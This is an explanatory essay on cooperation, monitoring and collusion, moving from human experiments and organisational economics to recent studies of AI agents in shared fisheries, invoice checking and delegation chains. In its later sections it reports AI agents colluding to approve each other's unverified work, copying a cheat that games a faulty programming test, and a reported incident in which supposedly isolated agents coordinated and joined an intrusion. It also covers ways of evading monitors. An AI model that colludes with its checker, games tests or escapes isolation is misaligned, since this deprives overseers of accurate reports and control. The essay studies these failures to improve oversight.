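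In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would police one another at a loss to themselves. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Every unit that a student paid into a common pot returned 0.4 to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 in total while the giver lost 0.6. In half of the rounds, members could punish one another after seeing who had given what, paying 1 unit for every 3 they deducted from someone. Students never met the same people twice, so a punisher could not profit from the offender's better behaviour later.

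Without punishment, giving collapsed, and by the sixth and last round about three-quarters of the students gave 5 units or less. With punishment, about three-quarters gave 15 or more. About 84% of the students punished somebody at least once, mostly those who had given less than average. It seems that enough people will pay to punish free-riders, even with nothing to gain, to keep giving high.

This doesn't happen everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities around the world and reported it in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities people also punished those who had given generously, and there the chance to punish did little to increase cooperation. A group that polices itself needs some agreement about what counts as an offence.

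### What limits cooperatives

Cooperatives may need fewer supervisors, but they are rare, and the usual explanations concern money and politics more than monitoring. A worker-owner has her savings and her job in the same firm, and loses both if it fails. When a cooperative does well, its shares become expensive and young workers can't afford them. The members may then hire outsiders who earn ordinary wages and have no stake in the result, or sell the firm to a conventional owner and retire on the proceeds.

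In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Henry Hansmann gives most weight to the difficulty of making decisions together. Worker ownership is most common where the owners do similar work and have similar interests, as in plywood mills or law firms. When machine operators, engineers and salespeople all have votes, they disagree about pay and investment, and the company can lose more money through these disputes than it saves on supervisors. By this account, peer monitoring suits an accounts department of ten clerks who do the same job, but worker control would probably work poorly in a company with 40 kinds of job.

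### AI agents in a shared fishery

Researchers have since put AI agents into much the same situations. Most of the commons tests are based on GovSim, a simulation introduced by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Agents decide how much to take from a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, and then talk. What they leave grows back, up to a limit. All but the strongest models of the time destroyed the resource, and even the best survival rate was below 54%. When the agents couldn't talk, they overused the resource by 22%.

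*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) added elections. In groups of eight, four candidates each proposed a harvest plan and the other agents voted. The winner then saw exactly what everyone had caught and reported to the group, so the leader was also a monitor whom the group could replace. Agents did not have to follow the plan, and the leader could lie in the report. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more in total than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long.

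The researchers had instructed some candidates to care about the group and others to care about themselves. Voters mostly chose the former. Elections were still no better than having a good leader to begin with. These are the results for GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful:

| | Rounds survived, out of 6 | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 1.9 | 118 |
| Elected leader | 4.5 | 179 |
| Permanent leader who cares about the group | 5.8 | 221 |
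| Permanent leader who competes with the group | 1.1 | 101 |

An election mainly protects a group against the outcome in the last row of the table. Catches were also more unequal with elections, because competitive candidates took more fish. Part of the gain over leaderless groups may come from the candidates' personalities, since the leaderless groups had only agents with neutral instructions. All three models are now old.

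Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, went further and let the agents pass binding laws. Five agents sharing a fishery wrote their proposals as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and showed the agents what it would do before they voted. Laws that passed ran automatically in every later round. They could cap catches, fine members, share out savings or expel a member. Each agent needed seven fish a round and starved once its savings ran out. A group succeeded if the fishery lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled a member.

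Rehm ran eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two versions of Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 3. When the lake could feed everyone, 30 of 40 groups with laws succeeded, compared with 21 of 40 without. Five of the eight models did better with laws, and only Mistral Small 4 did worse. The overall gain is promising but uncertain, because it was one of six comparisons and is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

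When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, laws hardly helped. One group in 40 succeeded with them and none without. Across all conditions, about 17% of the agents' proposals would have expelled an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed. In a separate test, Rehm put different forms of one expulsion law to voters. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would come only in some later crisis. Giving the agents more time to reason raised the number of successful groups to 11 in 40, and these groups always succeeded by reducing their membership. A starting reserve of 100 fish also raised the number to 11, nearly always by feeding everyone.

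Ostrom's third principle, that users should be able to change their own rules, seems to help AI agents when a good rule benefits everyone. It helps much less when every workable rule hurts someone the voters can identify. A company that wants its agents to agree on how to ration a budget should probably have them settle the rule before anyone knows whose work it will cut.

### Which mechanisms raise cooperation

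The fishery tests each change one institution. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several on the same models and games. One of their four games is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other nothing. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, and then changed the game in one of these ways:

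- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, for an unknown number of rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round and see what those partners did recently.
- **Mediation.** A player can hand its decision to a mediator with a published plan, for example to cooperate if both players have delegated and otherwise to defect. Delegating to this mediator is never worse than defecting.
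- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector must pay the other player 2, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting whatever the other player does.

The players designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, a player scores 0 if it earns what it would when everybody defects, and 1 if it earns what it would when everybody cooperates. With contracts, a player can score above 1 by collecting payments from another player.

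| | None | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
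| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The scores are earnings, so a model can score low because others exploited it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous under contracts. The two weakest models often failed to use a mediator that would have helped them.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every one of these mechanisms can in theory sustain full cooperation among selfish players, though for reputation to do so, players may also need to see the history of their partners' earlier partners. That history lets players tell justified punishment from plain defection and identify second-order free-riders, who cooperate with everyone and never punish. Yet when the researchers gave models this extra history, the average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Models even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

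Reputation worked far better in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, but they instructed some agents to be public-spirited and repeatedly asked all of them how others saw them. The models in CoopEval had only the record and an instruction to score points. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand, since an agent can see at once what a contract pays but has to work out what a partner's history means. Tewolde adds that a reputation system in which agents first agree on a norm might do better, so the ranking applies only to the versions tested.

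The researchers also simulated what happens if users keep switching to whichever model earns most. Without any mechanism, the average score fell to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99 as users abandoned the models that used the mechanism badly. So a market of self-interested agents can sustain cooperation if the rules reward it.

The experiments differ greatly from Ostrom's villages because software carries out every contract and law perfectly, so no agent has to spend its own points to catch or punish a cheat. Ostrom complained that theorists of human institutions also assumed that an outsider would enforce the rules for free. The experiments show that AI agents can write and accept useful rules, but they don't show whether the agents would police those rules if they had to spend their own points to do it.

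### Designing institutions for AI agents

The fact that software can enforce rules may be reason enough not to rely on agents' goodwill. In the Cournot market, too, automatic penalties reduced collusion, while a written prohibition made no reliable difference. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that AI researchers have concentrated on individual agents and should now study the rules that govern populations of them. Törnberg draws seven principles from Ostrom and others. Agents that benefit from a shared good should contribute to it, and others should be able to challenge those in authority. Jobs that call for different standards should go to different bodies. Judgements should come from independent sources and stay open to correction. People should set the goals, and everyone should expect to revise the rules.

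Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing, where AI agents can write papers much faster than anyone reviews them. Under one proposed rule, an operator would earn credits by having its agents review papers and spend them to submit papers. This addresses the second-order free-rider problem, since nobody could use the system without helping to police it. Törnberg admits that the rule might produce many careless reviews, and suggests reviewing the reviews.

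In the same essay, Törnberg warns that principles from human groups may not carry over, because they often rely on lasting identities, and an operator can copy or replace an agent. This weakens reputation, and it also undermines limits on membership and voting, since an operator with 100 copies of an agent could cast 100 votes. Törnberg therefore wants to hold the operators accountable, and treats each principle as a hypothesis to test. Such tests are easier with AI agents than with villages, because researchers can run the same agents under two sets of rules. That would avoid much of the doubt about cause and effect in the studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed. Törnberg has built a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, along these lines and so has a stake in the idea, but reports no results from it yet.

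*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of some 10,000 AI research agents that already operates under designed institutions. The agents compete for computing budget, and some are sceptics, whose job is to propose replications and tests of other agents' results. A sceptic's proposal competes for budget like any other, and a negative result counts as a contribution. Sceptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

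Groups do sometimes check each other's claims. One group claimed that building a language model up from a smaller trained one saves computing power. Another group, with no stake in the claim, rebuilt the experiment under stricter accounting and found an advantage more than twice as large. Other groups then tested the claim and did not all agree. Asaria and colleagues built the system themselves. They have not yet compared it with an unorganised population on the same budget, so nobody knows how much the institutions add.

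The invoice company can borrow the cheapest of these ideas from Valencia and give the checking to an agent that needs the result. Suppose a second agent keeps the stock records and has to enter the quantity that arrived, taken from the delivery record. If the first agent paid for 100 boxes and the record shows 60, the second agent can't finish its job until somebody explains the difference. The company gets a check on every delivery without paying for a separate inspection. But this depends on the second agent reporting the gap, and it could just as easily enter 100 instead.

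## Collusion and shared faults among agents

If both agents enter 100 boxes instead of 60, they may be colluding, or they may have made an honest mistake in reading the same delivery record. The damage is the same either way, and the company has paid for a second check that adds little to the first.

### Tirole's supervisor

Most theories of delegation have one principal and one agent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) adds a supervisor between them. The 1985 working paper behind that article gives the example of a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived, and so hires an engineer to inspect a sample and report the faults.

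The engineer gets a flat salary, so if the worker can't pay her, she gains nothing by lying and the owner can safely base the worker's pay on her reports. But if the worker can pay her secretly, she loses nothing by leaving out a fault, and the two can share what the worker gains. In Tirole's example, her reports then become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire her.

The owner can try to outbid the worker. If a reported fault costs the worker 100, he would pay the engineer up to 100 to leave it out, so the owner has to offer her at least 100 to report it. If the owner raises the penalty to 500, her reward has to rise to 500, which is another objection to combining rare checks with enormous penalties. The owner can fund her reward from a fine, but dismissing the worker raises no money. The reward can be smaller when the worker offers favours instead of cash, as Tirole expects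 in most cases. If a favour that costs the worker 100 is worth only 60 to the engineer, a reward of 60 is enough.

Such rewards tempt the engineer to invent faults. They also fail if the engineer and the worker make their deal before the work begins, because the worker can then put in less effort while the engineer reports every fault, collects the rewards and refunds the worker's fines. To prevent this, the owner has to tie the engineer's pay to some other sign of quality, such as customers' returns. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the case of a worker who pays the supervisor to stop looking. The planted errors that keep clerks reading their files would also help against this kind of collusion.

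Tirole cites the work of the sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that such coalitions exist. Crozier studied a Paris accounting office and the French state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their workers. Tirole argues that long relationships make these coalitions easier to sustain, which may be why organisations hire outside consultants and move officials from post to post. The prospect of future business can keep an agent honest with its principal, but it can also encourage the agent to collude with its checker.

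### AI agents that waive a check

AI agents can collude without a bribe. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents looked for bugs in programs and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had received its partner's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, and the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so the rules always required them to reject. But each verdict that correctly judged the partner's work earned 10 points, and accepting usually earned those points. Many pairs learned to accept based on a summary.

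Cahyono saved 15 of these pairs for each of three models, then resumed each pair from the same point with different changes. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward had ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
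| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ended and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Escalating fines had reduced collusion in the Cournot market, but here an unexplained penalty had no significant effect, and an explained penalty worked well on only one model.

Replacing one member of the pair was no more reliable. When the reward had ended, the newcomer always followed the rule, but its experienced partner kept accepting unverified work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept unverified work too. This happened even when the newcomer ran on a different model, with 69 of 90 such pairs colluding again within five episodes. Rotating staff, which Tirole's theory favours, therefore did little here while the reason to collude remained.

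The best remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. This suggests that they had been skipping an impossible rule when the work looked sound, and "collusion" is a strong word for that. A company that finds its agents skipping a check should first ask whether they can carry it out.

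### The arithmetic of shared faults

Checkers can also fail together without colluding. Suppose three AI checkers examine every invoice and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of the errors (10% × 10% × 10%).

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, such as a date format they all misread. The blind spot contains 5% of all errors, and none of the checkers catches those. Each checker also independently misses 1 in 19 of the remaining errors, but all three rarely miss the same one, so this adds only 0.01%. Together they miss about 5% of errors, 50 times as many as independent checkers would.

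| Checkers | Errors that all miss, if independent | Errors that all miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | almost none | 5% |

If the agents make 50 errors a day, three independent checkers let one through every 20 days. Three checkers with the shared blind spot let through two or three a day, and adding seven more makes almost no difference.

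### How often language models err together

Researchers describe shared errors by their correlation ρ, which is 0 if two checkers err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example it is about 0.47. A group of *n* checkers with an average correlation of ρ carries roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, so the three in the example are worth about one and a half.

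Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some items were ambiguous, so some of the measured errors may be reasonable disagreement with the human majority. Most of the models are also now old.

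Newer models make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, higher than in the invoice example, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors.

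When models share faults, a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

### How cheating spreads

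Agents that see one another's work can also pick up faults they didn't start with. Vaid studied the faulty programming test in 17 preregistered experiments, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments used about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected.

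When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat labelled as accepted. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it.

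Vaid suggests that agents learn from an accepted cheat both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. The effect of the label supports the idea that agents take acceptance as permission. Learning the method would explain why rejected cheats also spread, since agents still saw code that passed the faulty test.

Seeing an accepted cheat influenced agents mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

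Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one problem, 11% of the remaining agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Cheating didn't spread on a different problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

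Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When an honest agent warned its team before the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came afterward, 82% cheated. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

Most of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Models may also rank differently in other settings. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The invoice company should be careful about letting agents look up past approvals, because they may all learn a shortcut from one wrongly approved invoice, and marking it as an error later may not undo that. Removing it from the record might work better, but Vaid didn't test this.

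### Agents that act for a group

Vaid's agents copied one another, but each still worked on its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated began to cooperate. It also reports that about 700 of them joined an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

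The deterrence condition assumes that an agent compares its own gain with its own loss. Suppose a shortcut gives each of 100 agents a gain of 5, and the agent that takes it loses 100 if the company finds out. A chance of detection above 5% deters an agent that cares only about itself. An agent that counts the others' gains as its own weighs 500 against 100, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it. A penalty on its own score also won't deter an agent that already expects to fail its task.

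Penalising all 100 agents would bring the required chance of detection back to 5%, because the group would then lose 10,000. But this punishes agents that did nothing wrong and gives every agent a reason to hide a breach that has already happened. Controlling which agents can communicate and what they can access together is safer. A company can't learn how often its agents will act for a group from one incident or from testing them one at a time.

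### Checkers from different developers

One possible remedy for shared faults is to use a checker from another developer. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from its being a different model. A small model from a third developer did no better than Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

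In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different developers shared errors about as much as models from one developer did. Combining leading models with small open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, gave more independent judgements, because the correlation between the two kinds was only 0.07. But independence is of limited use if the extra checkers are much weaker. On the 400 pairs, six leading and five small models voting together were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different developers.

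A different company name is therefore poor evidence of independence. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines independent checking by technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions while licensing the same AI model, and argues for testing the pair directly to measure their independence. The invoice company can do this by giving two checkers the same 200 invoices with planted errors. If each checker misses 20 and their misses are independent, about two invoices should get past both. If ten do, the checkers share half of their misses.

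### Separate duties

Dividing the work into roles is another common remedy. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Tribunal" built to check 300 factual claims. Two AI roles proposed evidence for and against each claim, a program checked their quotations, and an AI auditor judged each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. A small model working alone was right on 186 claims. Letting the Tribunal overrule it whenever it reached a verdict raised this to 195, but asking the small model five times and taking a vote gave 196 at a similar cost. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more accurate or more independent of the single model's.

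This experiment concerned honest errors. Separate duties may still help against collusion, because more agents would have to take part, but only if those agents don't just follow one another. Törnberg proposes that reviewers record their judgements before seeing anyone else's, which would also limit the copying that Vaid found. Törnberg has not yet tested this.

Adding a different kind of check may help more than giving a language model another role. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven AI judges with the result of a separate verification procedure, which raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points where the vote was split four to three. The company could likewise have ordinary software compare amounts and dates whenever its AI checkers disagree. But if all the checkers miss the same error, they won't disagree, so the company also has to spot-check invoices that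 every checker passed.

### Rewards for reporting

Competition authorities break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price cartel. It also cites American evidence that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips.

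Offers of immunity for confessing work partly by making colluders distrust each other. Suppose each of two colluders gains 30 and would lose 100 if caught. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching them, staying silent has an expected value of 20 for each. If the fear that the other will confess raises the total chance of being caught above 30%, that expected value becomes negative and immunity looks attractive.

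Idowu and colleagues propose giving immunity to the first AI agent that reports a scheme, and adding agents whose only job is to report misconduct. Both ideas are mostly untested. Agarwal and colleagues did reward an AI auditor for catching bad work, but under fixed rewards it made almost no difference to the solver. Vaid's honest agents warned their teammates without any reward, so the results show that warnings can work, but not that rewarding them would produce more. Immunity may also fail with agents that put their group first, because it relies on self-interest, as penalties do.

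The timing of reports matters whatever the company offers. An invoice agent should be able to report a doubt directly to a clerk before the system marks the payment as approved because, according to Vaid's results, a warning does much less good once other agents have seen the approval.

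## Chains of delegation

So far the company has given each invoice agent its task directly. An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which takes its instructions from that agent. In many AI systems, one agent already divides a job among others this way. The company then depends on agents it never instructed directly, and its instructions can change before they reach those agents.

### Control loss

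Firms with several levels of management have long had this problem. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, and argued that the shares multiply from level to level. If each link carries out 95% of what the link above intended, then after *n* links

share that survives = 0.95ⁿ

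Five links leave 77% and ten leave 60%.

Williamson attributed much of the loss to garbled messages. He cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a drawing down a line. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people copied it, each from the previous copy. Control loss therefore occurs even when everyone in the firm wants the same thing, and conflicting aims make it worse.

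In Williamson's model, this limits how large a firm can profitably grow. Suppose a worker who did exactly what the top manager wanted would produce $150 a day, and earns $100. Each manager has ten subordinates, and each link preserves 90% of control. Leaving managers' pay aside, the daily figures are:

| Links from top to bottom | Workers | Value of output | Wages | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
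| 1 | 10 | $1,350 | $1,000 | $350 |
| 2 | 100 | $12,150 | $10,000 | $2,150 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $109,350 | $100,000 | $9,350 |
| 4 | 10,000 | $984,150 | $1,000,000 | −$15,850 |

Each new level of management multiplies wages by ten but output by only nine. Giving each manager fewer subordinates may improve control at each level, but the firm then needs more levels to reach the same number of workers.

### When a link checks its inputs

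The formula assumes that each link loses the same share of what reaches it, regardless of what earlier links did, and that no link repairs an earlier mistake. Suppose every agent checks its work before passing it on and fixes 70% of the errors it can notice. If agents have only the message from the previous link, they can fix their own mistakes but not earlier ones, so each link loses 1.5% instead of 5%. If they also have the original instruction, they can fix earlier mistakes too.

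| Links | No checks | Checks against the previous message | Checks against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 93% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 86% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% | 98% |

When each agent can see the company's original wording, the loss stops growing, no matter how long the chain is. This is a strong argument for attaching that wording to every sub-task.

Shared faults also change the result. If all five links misread the same 5% of instructions, the chain still gets 95% right, because the later links misread only the instructions that the first already misread. However, checking helps very little in that case.

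Economists disagree about whether checks can stop the loss. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could let an organisation grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reject this because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That holds for a link in the chain that has only the copy, but a link that can look up the original can correct the copy.

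In their own simulation, a boss with a slightly wrong picture of the work asks slightly wrong questions, and an honest subordinate's answers make the picture worse. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. The result depends on their assumption that distortion grows disproportionately as information gets worse; an earlier version without that assumption produced no collapse. All of the boss's information also came through the same subordinate. An agent that coordinates others could avoid that problem by sometimes reading the source documents itself.

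### Supervising the supervisors

Williamson's basic model takes the loss at each link as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, made that loss depend on how supervision works. They found that the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the size of the firm if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, but may limit it if they can.

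Suppose people work only while someone is watching, and a supervisor who works full time can watch each subordinate 80% of the time. The first level of supervisors then works 80% of the time and watches the next level only 64% of the time. The level below that is watched only 51% of the time, because the shares multiply, as in Williamson's formula.

If checks are unpredictable and everyone earns enough to fear dismissal, everyone works all the time. No effort is lost between levels, and a new level costs only the pay of its supervisors. If each supervisor has ten subordinates, the firm never needs more than about one supervisor for every nine workers, however many levels it adds. Calvo and Wellisz also explain why a firm might pay people more at higher levels even if they are no more able than those below. A supervisor who slacks affects everyone beneath her, so the firm has more reason to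 make her job worth keeping.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn regard Camacho and White's reply, *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1981), as a mathematical refutation of the no-limit result. Later work also found reasons why tall hierarchies perform worse. Qian's *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (1994) combined the two earlier models and found that as a hierarchy expands without better technology, workers put in less effort for less pay, while top managers work harder for more pay. In McAfee and McMillan's *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (1990), the problem comes from private information. Agents who know more than the principal can collect rents, the principal distorts their pay to recover some of those rents, and the resulting waste varies with the length of the hierarchy.

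Even if Calvo and Wellisz are right, their result concerns slacking, while Williamson was also concerned with instructions getting garbled as they are passed down. A well-paid supervisor who faces unpredictable checks can still misunderstand an instruction. Williamson's model is the safer guide for chains of AI agents, because an agent with no wage to lose may not respond to the threat of a check, and any agent can drop a condition when it rewrites a task for the next one.

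### Who should monitor whom

AI agents can also supervise one another. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models one supervisor and a team of identical worker agents, and makes these assumptions:

- The principal sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output, and the noise grows faster than the team.
- Every agent responds to pay and dislikes risk. For an AI agent, a very low payment might use up its computing budget and shut it down.
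- The supervisor can spend resources on making the measure more accurate, but the principal can't see whether it does.

The principal pays the workers and the supervisor each a share of the measured output. Like the workers, the supervisor dislikes risk, so it reduces the noise in the measurement to steady its own pay, which steadies the workers' pay too. The principal can therefore get useful monitoring without watching the supervisor.

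Ray finds that the principal should respond to a noisier environment mainly by shrinking the team. If the noise grows as a fixed power of team size, the workers' share of the output shouldn't change. A paid supervisor is most useful when noise is moderate. With little noise, a fixed monitoring system is good enough, and with a lot of noise, motivating the supervisor becomes too expensive.

Ray also concludes that the best supervisors should monitor the best workers, where "best" means needing the fewest resources for the same effort. Suppose the variance of the noise grows with the square of team size. In Ray's profit formula, halving the supervisor's costs then doubles profit, and halving the workers' costs multiplies it by eight, largely because bigger teams become worthwhile. If an ordinary supervisor with ordinary workers earns 100, the possible pairings earn:

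| | Ordinary workers | Better workers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervisor | 100 | 800 |
| Better supervisor | 200 | 1,600 |

A principal with one of each earns 1,700 by putting the better supervisor with the better workers, and 1,000 by pairing them the other way.

The company should probably assign its better checker to its weaker agents, the opposite of what Ray's model recommends. Suppose one group of agents gets 99% of invoices right and another 90%, and the company has one checker that catches 90% of errors and one that catches half. Each checks 100 invoices from one group. With the better checker on the weaker agents, they fix 9.5 errors on average, compared with 5.9 the other way round. The advice differs because Ray's supervisor measures output so that pay can follow effort, but doesn't fix errors. Measuring output this way is useful only if the agents respond to pay. Ray's model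 also has only one level of supervision and leaves out collusion between the supervisor and the workers.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Tomašev and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind, consider longer chains in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They list eleven features of a task, from cost to complexity, that should shape how an agent delegates it. These bear most directly on monitoring:

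| Feature | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Criticality, or how much harm a failure would do | Follow how the agent works as well as what it produces |
| Duration | Track progress on long tasks, so that someone can reassign them |
| Uncertainty | Bring in a person when something unexpected happens, instead of only at fixed points |
| Verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result | Automate easy checks; for the rest, use a highly trusted agent or expert review |
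| Reversibility | If a step can't be undone, stop or ask a person when something goes wrong |
| Contextuality, or how much sensitive information the task needs | Limit what the monitor sees, for example with proofs that reveal only that a calculation was correct |

An agent should keep splitting a task until someone can check each piece. The agent should skip this procedure for short, predictable and unimportant tasks, because negotiating and checking would take more effort than the tasks are worth.

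Each agent in a chain should pass on less authority than it has. An agent that can read every company record and prepare payments might give its sub-agent permission to read only one delivery record. Tomašev and colleagues suggest digital permits that each agent can restrict further before passing them on. Some agents may also need outside approval before they grant permissions, because an agent that is good at a task can still be a poor judge of other agents.

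When agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, A usually can't monitor C directly. Instead, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then has to judge how well B monitors C, perhaps by relying on an outside body that has certified B's methods. If C's mistake harms A, A holds B responsible even though C was at fault, and B seeks compensation from C.

In a long chain, nobody may end up clearly responsible to the person at the top. Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. They also worry that each agent will pass on any request that breaks no explicit rule, even if it no longer matches what the person wanted, so they want agents to question requests that are ambiguous in context.

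The weak point is B's report, because a signature shows who wrote it but not whether it is true. Cahyono's pairs of agents approved each other's work from summaries even though the rules required complete logs, and the same habit could go unnoticed at every link in a chain of signed approvals. Accepting responsibility also means little for an agent that owns nothing, so a person or company has to back the agent's promise.

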